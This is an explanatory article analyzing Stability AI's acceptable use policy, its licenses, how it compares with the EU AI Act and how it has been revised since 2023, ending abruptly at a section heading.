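# Stability AI's Acceptable Use Policy and Its Revisions

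## What does the policy forbid, and to whom does it apply?

Stability AI is a generative AI company best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn a written description into an image. Its other models produce video, audio, three-dimensional objects and text. Customers can use some of these through the company's products, Brand Studio and Stable Audio, or through an API, which lets other software use a model running on the provider's servers. Stability also publishes the weights of many models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without the company's involvement.

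An acceptable use policy (AUP) is a developer's binding list of things users may not do with its models or services. Developers usually place it in their terms of service or in a model's license, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains, and they choose many of the prohibitions themselves. All ten leading developers that the Stanford researchers cataloged in 2023 published such rules. A model card, by contrast, describes how the developer trained a model, what the model is for and where it tends to fail. It may warn against certain uses, but those warnings are not binding.

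Stability has a single AUP for all its technology. The current version is dated September 30, 2026, but the provisions described below come from the previous one, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on July 31, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes six clauses of the 2026 text, including the bans on social scoring and on non-consensual face databases. All six match the 2025 wording, which is good evidence that those clauses were carried over but only weak evidence that the rest were.

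### Scope, age limit and sanction

The 2025 policy applies to anyone who accesses, uses or distributes Stability's models, products, APIs, software or "other materials", whether for commercial, academic or private purposes. It expressly covers self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented computers, and access through other companies' platforms. A student running Stable Diffusion on a home graphics card is therefore under the same rules as an advertising agency that pays for the API, and so is someone who uploads a modified model for others but never generates a picture. The licenses make the policy legally binding on people who never open an account with Stability.

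Users must be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher age. Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect from September 30, 2026, makes an exception for the audio services, which people aged 13 and over may use if a parent or guardian permits it, supervises them and accepts the terms on their behalf. Until then, the minimum age for audio was also 18, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The minimum age for all other services remains 18.

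This may have left the company's documents in conflict. The new terms incorporate the AUP, so if the 2026 policy keeps the old age sentence, it bars a 14-year-old whom the terms allow. ConductAtlas's summary of the 2026 policy gives 18 as the minimum age, but a language model wrote that summary and no person checked it. The terms would not clearly resolve such a conflict, because other Stability terms that apply to "any portion of our technology" take precedence over them, but the policy is also part of them.

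The only sanction in the 2025 policy is loss of access. If Stability learns of a violation, it "may suspend or terminate" the user's access to its products and services, but it doesn't have to. The company does commit to reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the authorities. The main difficulty for enforcement is that self-hosting users have no account to close.

### The six groups of prohibitions

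The longest group concerns violations of the law and of other people's rights. It includes infringing intellectual property and privacy rights, sharing personal information without consent, and eight practices that Stability lists as violations of "AI laws".

The policy's rules on children forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM), grooming, trafficking, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and "suggestive depictions of minors". The last category does not require an explicit image or a real child, so a drawing of an invented character can violate the policy.

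The policy's section on sexually explicit content bans non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. It also bans illegal pornography and any content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". This last ban is much broader than the other two because it covers legal pornography of consenting or fictional adults.

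The rules on emotional and physical harm forbid hateful content, encouragement of self-harm, support for terrorism, extreme gore and the making of "any illegal or regulated weapons". The word "regulated" extends the ban to some legal weapons. Many countries regulate hunting rifles, for example, so a licensed gunmaker who used a Stability model to help develop one would breach the policy without breaking the law.

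Users may not bypass safeguards, open new accounts to get around a ban, or produce malware. The safeguards clause matters most to people who run models at home. Early Stable Diffusion software came with a filter that blacked out explicit images, and users could disable it with a small change to the code. On its face, the clause forbids disabling such a filter, even on a user's own machine.

The last group covers deception: misinformation, impersonation without consent or legal right, and content that may disrupt elections or court proceedings, such as material that discourages people from voting.

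Most of these are outright bans, including those on CSAM and malware. Other clauses set conditions on uses that Stability otherwise allows. The clearest example concerns advice on essential services, including health. A user may provide such advice with a Stability model only if a qualified professional reviews it and the user discloses both the AI assistance and its possible limitations. Because the policy joins these two requirements with "and", a clinic that had a dietitian check an AI-drafted meal plan but did not tell patients that AI had helped write it would still breach the policy.

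The policy also has a clause on disclosing AI use. Operators must make clear that a person is interacting with AI where this is not apparent, and users may not mislead others about the nature of an output, for instance by pretending that a human made it. The clause does not require every output to be labeled. Posting an AI-generated landscape without a label does not obviously break the rule, but entering it in a painting competition as one's own brushwork does. For the company's own services, the 2026 terms also forbid users to knowingly remove watermarks or other markings that identify an output as AI-generated.

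The policy bans sharing personal information, impersonating others and building face databases unless there is consent, but it bans sexual content regardless of consent.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The eight practices in the "AI laws" list match, in the same order, the eight that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act originally banned outright. The Act is a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU. The European Commission noted in a review of the Article 5 bans that they have applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules for enforcing them since August 2, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) summarizes the eight original bans. Stability's list differs from them mostly in the conditions.

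| Practice | Condition for the ban in the 2025 policy | Condition for the ban in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | They can distort an informed decision and harm is likely | They materially distort behavior, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or social and economic situation | None | Material distortion of behavior and significant harm, as above |
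| Social scoring | Detrimental or unfavorable treatment follows | The treatment is also unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from |
| Predicting crime by individuals | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personal traits | Much the same, with an exemption for tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Face recognition databases | No consent | Untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV |
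| Inferring emotions at work or in education | No medical or safety reason | The same |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | None | Much the same, with an exemption for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification in public for law enforcement | None | None of three exceptions applies |

The policy is broader than the Act in most rows, most of all in the last. The Act lets police use live identification, under strict conditions, to search for particular victims or missing people and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Stability's policy has none of these exceptions, so a police force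 looking for an abducted child could comply with the Act and still violate the policy. Stability also omits the word "remote", which in the Act limits the ban to systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Without that word, the clause seems to cover an officer who checks a driver's fingerprint at the roadside.

The clause on social scoring shows the same pattern. According to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), one test under the Act is whether the unfavorable treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. Stability dropped that test. Read literally, its clause would stop a shop from using a Stability language model to identify customers who repeatedly abuse its returns policy and then refusing them further refunds, even if the refusal were fair.

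Stability's policy forbids building face databases without consent, while the EU AI Act forbids building them by indiscriminate scraping. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that scrapes social media indiscriminately to build a database of several billion faces. Stability's clause also forbids this, since nobody could get consent from so many people. But an employer who built a small database from staff photographs without asking would breach only Stability's clause. Stability's ban on biometric inference is closer to the Act, its model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act prohibits specific inferences and not biometric categorization as such, and the same is true of Stability's policy.

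How much of this extra breadth is real depends on how one reads the list's opening words, "violations of AI laws, such as". Each item may be a ban in its own right, in which case Stability has extended a stricter version of Article 5 to users everywhere, including countries with no comparable law. Or the items may only be examples of ways to break AI laws, in which case police who act within one of the Act's exceptions break no AI law and so do not breach the policy. The second reading fits the grammar better, but the first fits the document's heading, an acceptable use policy, and the unqualified wording of the items. A cautious user would have to assume the first. The ambiguity matters mainly for the company's language models, since image and music generators do few of the eight practices anyway.

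The EU has since added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2, 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate CSAM. Neither prohibition appears in the policy's 2025 "AI laws" list, though the policy bans both kinds of material elsewhere. More importantly, an AUP restrains users, while the new prohibitions also bind the provider. A company may not place a system on the EU market if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. An AUP can therefore be one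 of the safeguards, but it is hard to see how it could be enough alone, because the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models suited to a wide range of tasks, to disclose their acceptable use policies to companies that build those models into their own systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must give these companies documentation, which must include "the acceptable use policies applicable", according to the Commission's *Annex XII*. This duty leaves providers free to decide what their policies forbid. It has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

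Stability may not owe this duty for every model. Paragraph 2 of *Article 53* exempts models released under a free and open-source license. Stability's Community License fits that description poorly, since it is free only for research, non-commercial use and businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue. It is also unclear whether each of Stability's image and audio models counts as general-purpose. The answer makes little difference to the policy itself, because the company publishes it for everyone.

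### How precise is the wording?

The ban on content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence" is the clause most likely to affect a health charity that wants to illustrate a leaflet for teenagers on contraception, or an artist who wants a charcoal-style nude of an invented adult. Both projects are lawful in most countries.

The leaflet clearly relates to sexual intercourse, so the policy, read literally, forbids the charity from using a Stability model to make it. The charity's best defense is the heading above the clause, "We Prohibit Sexually Explicit Content". If the heading limits what follows, the policy allows a leaflet with plain text and modest diagrams. The separate ban on "illegal pornographic content" gives this narrower reading some support, because a ban on everything connected with sex would make that item nearly redundant. But the list begins with "This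 includes", which could equally mean that Stability counts everything on the list as explicit, even if an ordinary reader would not.

The nude shows no sexual act, is not illegal pornography, and depicts no real person whose consent would be needed. Only the heading could cover it, but a figure study is not sexually explicit in the usual sense. Read literally, the clause therefore permits the nude while forbidding the educational text, a result its drafters probably did not intend.

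Other rule-makers are more exact than Stability about nudity. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) prohibit "pornographic material or explicit nudity". The European Union gives far more detail in the recital to its new ban on intimate imagery. The ban does not cover nude material that depicts no identifiable person, or non-realistic artistic nudes that do not realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It also allows medical uses such as anatomical simulations. The clause on sexual content in Stability's 2025 policy has no exception for education, art, medicine or journalism.

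The same loose phrase, "relating to", appears in the ban on content about human trafficking, where it would cover a training video that teaches hotel staff to recognize victims. Stability is unlikely to close an anti-trafficking group's account over such a video, but the group would be relying on the company's good sense, since nothing in the clause protects it.

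## How does the policy bind someone who downloads a model?

The Community License from Stability AI (2024) gives a person who downloads Stable Diffusion 3.5 permission to use the weights and binds them to the policy. The license still carries its original date of July 5, 2024.

### What the Community License requires

The license applies to anyone who uses or distributes one of the covered models, any part of it, or a model derived from it. Clicking "I Accept" counts as agreement, and so does using or distributing the model. Before people could download Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Stability AI asked them to fill in a form with their name and email address and agree to the license then in force.

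Clause IV(b) of the license requires users to "adhere to the Documentation and Stability AI's AUP, which is hereby incorporated by reference". Incorporation by reference makes a separate document part of a contract by naming it there, so any breach of the policy is also a breach of the license. The clause covers outputs as well as the model. A designer who generates an innocuous portrait of a colleague and months later uses it to impersonate her breaches the license, even though generating the portrait was allowed.

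The license defines "Documentation" as any written information that Stability provides about its models or software, which would seem to include model cards. A licensee who ignores a warning in one of Stability's model cards may therefore be in breach, even though such warnings aren't normally binding.

"Derivative works" include fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further on new examples, and low-rank adaptations (LoRAs), small add-on files that change a model's style or subject matter. They also include any other model derived from a Stability model's output. So a person who generates ten thousand images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and trains another company's image model on them has made a derivative work without modifying Stability's weights. The images themselves are not derivative works. Whoever makes a derivative work owns it, subject to Stability's ownership of the original,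 but may use it only as the license allows.

Nobody may use the models or their outputs to create or improve a "foundational generative AI model", except Stability's own models and their derivatives. According to the FAQ in Stability AI's *Select a license*, fine-tunes and LoRAs do not count as foundational, but a new model architecture does.

Anyone who passes on a model or a derivative, or offers a product that uses one, must give recipients a copy of the license, keep an attribution notice and display the words "Powered by Stability AI". The license is "non-sublicensable", so that person cannot grant recipients rights to Stability's part of the model. Recipients must get those rights from Stability by accepting the same license, which also binds them to the policy.

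Stability may end the license if a user breaches any term. The user must then stop using the models and derivative works and delete them, but does not have to delete generated images. In *License Update*, the post that introduced the license, Stability promised never to ask users to delete images or fine-tunes as long as they did nothing illegal and did not "clearly violate" the license or the policy. The license itself does not require a violation to be clear. It also ends automatically once a business's annual revenue passes $1 million, and the duty to delete has no exception for that case. The business would then need a new license, which Stability is free to refuse.

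### Why a new version reaches old downloads

The Community License defines "AUP" as the policy at a particular web address, "as may be updated from time to time", rather than reproducing the policy. Stability AI had used the same words before 2024, in its *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023), dated November 21, 2023, and in a non-commercial research license dated December 6, 2023 (Stability AI, 2023). It used them again in the license for Stable Virtual Camera, a later non-commercial release (Stability AI, 2025).

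Suppose a hobbyist downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in October 2024 and has kept it on an offline computer ever since. The weights and the license have not changed, but the policy page has. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) records one version effective July 31, 2025 and another dated September 30, 2026. On the natural reading of the license, the hobbyist must now follow the 2026 version. Saving the license file in 2024 would not have preserved the old rules, because the file links to the policy but does not include its text.

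Older images may be affected too. The license governs the use of outputs, so publishing a 2024 image in December 2026 is arguably a use in 2026 and subject to the current rules. Nothing in the wording supports treating past conduct as a breach of a new rule.

The Community License does not require Stability AI to tell anyone when it changes the policy. In its July 2025 terms of service, which include the policy, the company did promise customers of its own services notice of updates "in accordance with applicable law". It also promises notice in *Core Models* (2025), the page that lists the models the Community License covers, but only when it withdraws a model. Downloaders therefore have to keep checking the policy page for the current rules, and those who dislike a revision can only stop using the model. The text of the license allows unannounced changes, though a court might be reluctant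 to enforce one.

### The 2024 license dispute

Stability introduced the Community License in response to a dispute over money and control, in which the policy was a side issue. On June 12, 2024, the company released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a non-commercial research license. Professional users needed a separate Creator License, which started at $20 a month according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). A company qualified for the Creator License if its annual revenue and its investment were each below $1 million and it had fewer than 1 million monthly users. Larger businesses had to negotiate an Enterprise license.

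Many users objected to the terms and to the model, which often drew human bodies badly. That June, Civitai, a site where people share models and the images made with them, temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 or trained on images it generated, citing the unclear license.

The December 2023 license helps explain why a platform would go that far. It already treated a model trained on another model's output as a derivative work and required users to delete derivative works on termination. A LoRA trained partly on images generated by Stable Diffusion 3 could therefore fall under Stability's terms, perhaps without its maker knowing where the images came from. The license also barred users from offering the models through a hosted service, although it let websites distribute the weights for download, and Civitai did both.

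Stability acknowledged in its July post that the commercial license had "caused some confusion and concern". The Community License made commercial use free for registered users with less than $1 million in annual revenue and dropped the tests based on investment and monthly users. It expressly allowed hosted services, and the company promised not to limit the number of images or other files that users could make. Stability also moved some older models to the new terms. A copy of the license in a public database, credited to Stability AI (2024), comes from the repository of Stable Video Diffusion, which was originally under the November 2023 license.

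None of this relaxed the use restrictions. The policy had applied to Stable Diffusion 3 from the start, and the launch FAQ, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, described the model as trained to resist requests that violated the policy. The new license kept the policy, the updating clause, the broad definition of derivative works and the duty to delete. It was stricter than the December 2023 text in that it banned using the models to build foundational ones. It also explicitly applied the policy to outputs, whereas the older license had only made permission to use the model conditional on following the policy.

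The change of license left some confusion. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, a launch post that the company edited on July 5, names the Community License in one place and the non-commercial research license in another. Anyone checking the terms of a particular copy should read the license file that came with it.

### Models under OpenRAIL licenses

Earlier Stable Diffusion models instead have OpenRAIL licenses, which list the use restrictions in an attachment and do not mention Stability's policy. The first, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), came from a research group and covers the 1.x models. Its copyright notice names the researchers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser "and contributors", but not Stability. A revised version, Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), covers the 2.x models. Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M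 License* (2023) covers SDXL 1.0, a larger image model released in July 2023, and names Stability as the copyright holder.

| Model | License | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CreativeML Open RAIL-M, August 22, 2022 | Fixed list in the license |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, November 24, 2022 | Fixed list in the license |
| SDXL 1.0 | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, July 26, 2023 | Fixed list in the license |
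| SDXL Turbo | Community License | The policy, as updated |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 | Community License | The policy, as updated |
| Stable Virtual Camera | Non-Commercial License, February 20, 2025 | The policy, as updated |

Names are a poor guide here, since SDXL 1.0 and SDXL Turbo fall on different sides of the line.

The fixed list for SDXL 1.0 has eleven items, including breaking the law, harming minors, defaming people and spreading false information to hurt someone. It has no general ban on sexual content, so it allows lawful pornography of consenting or fictional adults. On some subjects, though, the list is stricter than the policy. It forbids medical advice altogether, whereas the policy's 2025 version allows it after professional review and with disclosure.

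It is unclear whether Stability can still add its policy to these models. The 2025 policy binds anyone who uses "any Stability AI Technology", a term that includes the company's models, such as SDXL 1.0. The policy also mentions self-hosting under the Non-Commercial Research, Community and Enterprise licenses. It doesn't list OpenRAIL, but the word "including" before the list means that other licenses could be covered too, so the omission doesn't settle whether the policy applies to OpenRAIL models.

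The licenses themselves are a much bigger obstacle. Both the 2022 license for the 1.x models and the 2023 license for SDXL 1.0 grant a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license, subject to the conditions in the document, and neither lets the licensor add conditions later. Under the 2022 license, users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, but this provision does not cover changes to the list of restrictions. Someone who downloaded SDXL 1.0 in 2023 and follows its license already has all the permission they need, and a web page they never agreed to cannot easily take any of it away. Stability AI's position is even weaker for the 1.x models because others granted that license.

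Stability's own documents support the same reading. Its page of core models refers users of all other models to "each individual model's applicable license". Its terms of service, in both the July 2025 version and a later one, give open source license terms priority over the terms of service if they conflict. Civitai reached the same conclusion in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), which treated the new policy as binding for the core models and their derivatives but not for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or models derived from SDXL. Civitai had a commercial interest in this reading, but the license texts support it.

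The policy can still apply to users of an OpenRAIL model through a separate agreement. NVIDIA offers SDXL 1.0 on its own platform, and its *Model Overview* makes access conditional on agreeing to both the license and an acceptable use policy, apparently Stability's. Someone who downloads the same weights elsewhere agrees only to the license.

### Example: a small studio

An illustration studio with $400,000 in annual revenue might fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 on its own watercolors and charge customers to generate pictures on its website. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* encourages people to distribute and sell fine-tuned versions like this one.

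The Community License binds the studio, and the current policy binds it through clause IV(b). Because its purpose is commercial, the studio must register with Stability. The studio owns the fine-tuned model but would have to delete it if Stability ended the license for a breach. Customers' conduct could cause such a breach, because the 2025 policy forbids using the technology to "facilitate" prohibited content, and a studio that knowingly generates such content on its servers for a customer probably facilitates it.

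The customers' position is less clear. They never receive the weights, but they do use a derivative work, which is enough for the license to apply to them by its own terms. If the site counts as an "integrated end user product", they are exempt from the commercial use section, including its registration duty and revenue limit, but not from the clause that incorporates the policy. The 2025 policy also expressly covers access through other companies' platforms. The studio must give customers a copy of the license, but has no clear duty to make them agree to it or to the policy. A careful studio would write the policy into its own terms of service, so that it could act against a customer without relying on Stability's documents.

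Suppose the studio publishes its fine-tuned weights and a games company downloads them. By using the weights, the games company accepts the Community License, and with it the policy. It must check its own revenue against the $1 million limit, even though the studio is small. If someone steals the weights and never sees a license, it is harder to show that the thief agreed to any terms. But the thief has no permission from Stability or the studio, so the lack of a contract hardly improves the thief's position.

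If the studio uses Stability's API instead, it has no weights to copy, and the Community License does not apply. The terms of service, which include the policy, bind the studio. Under the July 2025 terms, the studio is responsible for whatever its customers submit through its account, and Stability can cut off access without notice. Those terms also forbid reselling the services without approval, and ConductAtlas lists a ban on selling or sublicensing them among the 2026 use restrictions. A site that did little more than pass requests to the API would therefore need Stability's approval. The customers' agreement is with the studio, though the policy is written to cover them too.

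If the studio starts from SDXL 1.0, it does not need to register, faces no revenue limit, and is not bound by Stability's policy. But its duties toward customers are heavier in one way, because under the OpenRAIL license it must include the fixed restrictions in its customer terms as an enforceable provision and require its users to comply. Anyone who later copies the fine-tuned weights is bound by the same restrictions, plus any terms the studio has added for its own modifications.

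The studio could accidentally lose this freedom by training its SDXL model on pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The resulting model would also be a derivative work under the Community License, so the policy and every later revision of it would apply.

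## How has the text changed since 2023?

Stability's policy has had at least three versions: an early one in use by late 2023, one that took effect on July 31, 2025, and one dated September 30, 2026. There is better evidence for the wording of some versions than others.

| Date | Known content of the policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2023 | It exists and applies to people who download Stable Video Diffusion | Stability AI's license for that model |
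| April 2024 | Bans weapons content and large-scale political advertising, but has no ban on training models on outputs | Stanford CRFM's study of 30 policies |
| July 31, 2025 | Bans sexually explicit content in general, lists eight violations of "AI laws", names self-hosting and third-party platforms | Stability AI's text |
| September 30, 2026 | At least six clauses the same as in 2025 | ConductAtlas's quotations |

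### The early policy

Stability seems to have started attaching the policy to its licenses in the second half of 2023. Stability AI's *Stable Beluga Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023), a language model license dated July 27, begins its definitions with "Agreement" and "Documentation". The Stable Video Diffusion license of November 21 defines "AUP" before both terms, and Stability AI's research license of December 6 also defines it. The company may have had a policy earlier without mentioning it in its licenses.

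In September 2023, Stability signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. According to Stanford CRFM, these include a promise to report publicly "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The promise may have prompted the company to write a policy or make it more prominent, but only the timing suggests this.

The best evidence of the policy's wording is a comparison of 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024, by Kevin Klyman of Stanford CRFM. The late-2023 licenses help to date the policy but contain no information about its wording.

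Klyman read every policy line by line and listed each distinct use that any of them prohibited. He then reread them and marked which of the listed uses each policy explicitly named. Different actions involving the same thing counted once, so he coded a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" simply as spam. He marked a category only if the policy's wording was nearly identical to it. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 categories, with a one or a zero in each cell.

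Stability's policy named 44 of the 127 categories, tied with Meta's for the most among developers of open-weight models. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 categories and those that kept their weights private averaged 20, although Anthropic, in the second group, named 69. Klyman suggests that the open-weight average is higher partly because of the standard lists in Responsible AI Licenses, the family that includes OpenRAIL. Those lists can't explain Stability's total, because Klyman coded the company's own standalone policy.

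These counts show how specific a policy is, not how much it forbids. A developer that separately names prostitution and sexual violence gets two marks, but forbids less than one that bans all sexual content in a single sentence and may get only one mark. The 44 categories are also not directly comparable with the roughly 30 entries in the 2025 policy, because many of those entries name several things that Klyman would have counted separately.

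He also measured how often each pair of policies agreed, counting a category as agreement if both policies named it or both left it out. Stability's policy was among the least typical. It agreed with at least 15 of the other 29 on at most 70% of the categories, and with Anthropic's on less than 60%, so the two differed on more than 50 categories. Amazon's cloud service offered models from both companies, so it would have had to enforce two quite different sets of rules.

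On three subjects, Klyman reports what Stability's text did or did not contain:

- **Political content.** The policy prohibited "generating or facilitating large-scale political advertisements, propaganda, or influence campaigns". The study counts Stability among nine developers that explicitly prohibited political content, but Klyman's blog post on the same data calls its rule a "middle ground". The post is the better guide here. A candidate who made one poster with Stable Diffusion would not obviously have broken a rule about large-scale advertising.
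- **Weapons.** Stability was one of only seven developers whose policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content.
- **Training on outputs.** Six policies explicitly banned training other models on a model's outputs, and another 16 banned building a competing service, which has much the same effect. Stability's was one of the eight that did neither.

The last finding applies only to the policy. Developers often put such restrictions in other documents, and Stability's licenses of late 2023 already treated a model trained on another model's output as a derivative work, which someone who read only the policy in April 2024 would have missed.

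### Was there a revision in 2024?

Stability changed its licenses in July 2024, but whether it also changed the policy that year is unclear.

Klyman's counts of Stability's prohibited uses differ slightly, but the difference doesn't establish whether the policy changed. His post of April 8, 2024 gives the number as "over 45", and the later study gives it as 44. The lower figure probably reflects adjustments to his categories, since Stanford CRFM's data repository for the post has 128 categories, one more than the study. Klyman notes that several developers changed their policies significantly while he was writing the post, but he doesn't name them.

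The 2025 policy's sentence on self-hosting almost certainly dates from July 2024 or later, because it refers to Stability's "Non-Commercial Research, Community or Enterprise Licenses" and the Community License was introduced that month. Stability could have added the sentence that summer, when it changed the licenses, or a year later with the other changes.

This uncertainty limits how much one can attribute to the 2025 revision. If the text Klyman read differs from the text of July 31, 2025, Stability made the change at some point in those 15 months, and dating it more precisely requires other evidence.

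### The revision of July 31, 2025

Stability very probably added its general ban on sexually explicit content in the update that Civitai described to its users on July 29, 2025. Klyman's post mentions only a narrow rule in Stability's early policy, which Meta also had, against illegally distributing material to minors, "including obscene materials". Civitai said the updated policy was "introducing new restrictions", among them a prohibition on sexually explicit content. Civitai had to change its own service because of the update, so it had good reason to check what was new.

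Before the 2025 revision, Stability already prohibited pornographic content on its image-generating bots for the chat platform Discord, under terms dated April 25, 2024 (Stability AI, 2024). Those terms were more exact than the 2025 policy, listing "visible genitalia, bare breasts, fully-nude buttocks" along with explicit sexual activity. An artist who asked the bot for a nude of an invented adult would have broken them, whereas the 2025 policy, read literally, seems to allow the picture. The 2025 revision mainly changed who had to follow such a rule. The Discord terms had never applied to a person running Stable Diffusion 3.5 at home, but the Community License made the revised policy binding on them.

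There is less evidence about when the list of "AI laws" was added. In early 2024, Klyman named five developers that restricted surveillance, and Stability was not one of them. He also singled out the Allen Institute for AI for its strong terms on real-time biometric identification by law enforcement. He would probably have mentioned Stability's ban on the same practice if it had existed then, so that item was probably added after April 2024. The other seven items were probably added at the same time, because all eight follow the order of the EU AI Act.

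The Discord terms already prohibited content that exploits people's vulnerabilities through "material distortion" of their behavior in a way likely to harm them, which is close to the Act's rules on manipulation and exploitation. But those terms did not address social scoring, crime prediction or face databases.

The express mention of self-hosting mostly confirmed an existing duty for people who downloaded certain models, because Stability's licenses had applied the policy to them since at least November 2023. The mention of third-party platforms may matter more, since someone who generates a picture on another company's website may never have seen a Stability license. It is uncertain whether the earlier policy covered such users. Klyman observed that developers' policies often failed to specify how they applied to use through third parties, but he was writing about developers in general.

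The 2025 policy lacks at least one earlier rule, the ban on large-scale political advertising, though it does prohibit misinformation and disrupting elections. A party that used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of truthful, clearly labeled campaign posters would probably have broken the early policy but could comply with the 2025 one. The revision is often stricter, but it is more permissive on ordinary campaigning. Civitai's announcement covers only sexual content, so Stability may have dropped the advertising rule before July 2025.

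The only reason the 2025 policy gives for its rules is to promote "safe and responsible use" of the company's technology. It does not explain why Stability banned sexually explicit content or why it did so then.

European law may explain part of the revision. The AI Act's duty to share acceptable use policies with other companies began two days after the revision took effect, so Stability may have updated its policy in preparation. This is an inference, and it explains the "AI laws" list much better than the sexual content ban, which the Act did not require. Stability may have added the ban to have one rule for hosted and downloaded models. The Discord terms are consistent with that, as is the fact that Stability AI's terms of service took effect on the same day as the policy.

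### The version dated September 30, 2026

ConductAtlas captured the latest policy on September 1, 2026, about four weeks before the date printed on it. Four of the six clauses ConductAtlas quotes come from the "AI laws" list, so at least half of that list is unchanged. The other two concern hateful content and reporting CSAM. None of the six comes from the section on sexually explicit content, the most disputed part of the 2025 text, so the quotes don't show whether Stability changed that section.

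More is certain about the terms of service revised for the same date, because both versions are public. An automated comparison in ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Terms of Service* (2026) counted 36 added sentences, 98 modified ones and one removed. Several of the changes bear on acceptable use:

| Subject | Terms of July 31, 2025 | Terms of September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 for all services | 13 for audio with a parent's permission and supervision, 18 for the rest |
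| AI markings | No rule on removing them | Users may not knowingly remove or obscure them |
| Competing models | No developing competing products or services, "including" by training AI models | No using the services or their outputs to build or improve a competing model |
| Promise to follow the policy | Covers submitting inputs | Covers generating outputs |
| Passing on access | No resale without approval | Customers may let their own users in through an integrated product |

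The watermark rule in the 2026 terms prohibits users from "knowingly" removing the AI marking from an output, unless Stability, its documentation or the law permits it. Someone whose software discards the marking without their noticing is therefore not in breach. The older terms did not address removal. They prohibited users from implying that a human had made an output, but a designer who stripped the marking from a picture and published it without comment did not imply this, at least not openly.

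ConductAtlas's machine-written summary calls the rule on competing models an expansion, which is only partly right. The new clause expressly covers outputs and fine-tuning, but it drops the general ban on developing competing products and services. Customers' guarantees have also changed. In 2025, customers guaranteed that submitting their inputs would not violate the policy. They now also guarantee that their use of the services to generate outputs will not violate it, so a customer whose harmless prompt produces a prohibited image may breach that guarantee.

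Stability had already set a minimum age of 13 in its Discord terms of April 2024, before it lowered the age for audio. Those terms also required users to be old enough to enter into a contract, which 13-year-olds in many places are not. The 2026 terms avoid this problem by requiring a parent or guardian to accept them, and make that adult responsible for the child's use.

Stability probably did not change the age rule in the policy itself to match. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary still gives 18 as the minimum age, closely follows the 2025 sentence, and mentions no exception for audio. But ConductAtlas does not quote the age sentence, so the summary could have omitted an exception.

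The new ban on removing watermarks is in Stability AI's terms of service, which apply to the company's own services, whereas the Community License incorporates only the Acceptable Use Policy. A person who runs Stable Diffusion 3.5 at home and deletes an AI marking from a picture therefore doesn't break the watermark clause. The 2025 policy's ban on bypassing "product safeguards or restrictions" might cover the deletion, but only if a marking counts as a safeguard.

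## Can the policy be enforced, and how have critics judged it?

Stability's power to enforce the policy depends on whose computer runs the model.

| Setting | What Stability can see | What it can do about a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own services | Prompts, outputs and accounts | Block the output, close the account, report CSAM | Users can get around filters |
| Hosting platforms | Models and images that the platform makes public | Ask the platform to remove them, or end its license | The platform has to cooperate |
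| Self-hosting | Nothing, unless the user publishes something | End the license and demand deletion, or sue | Stability must find the user and cannot check that the files are gone |

### The company's own services

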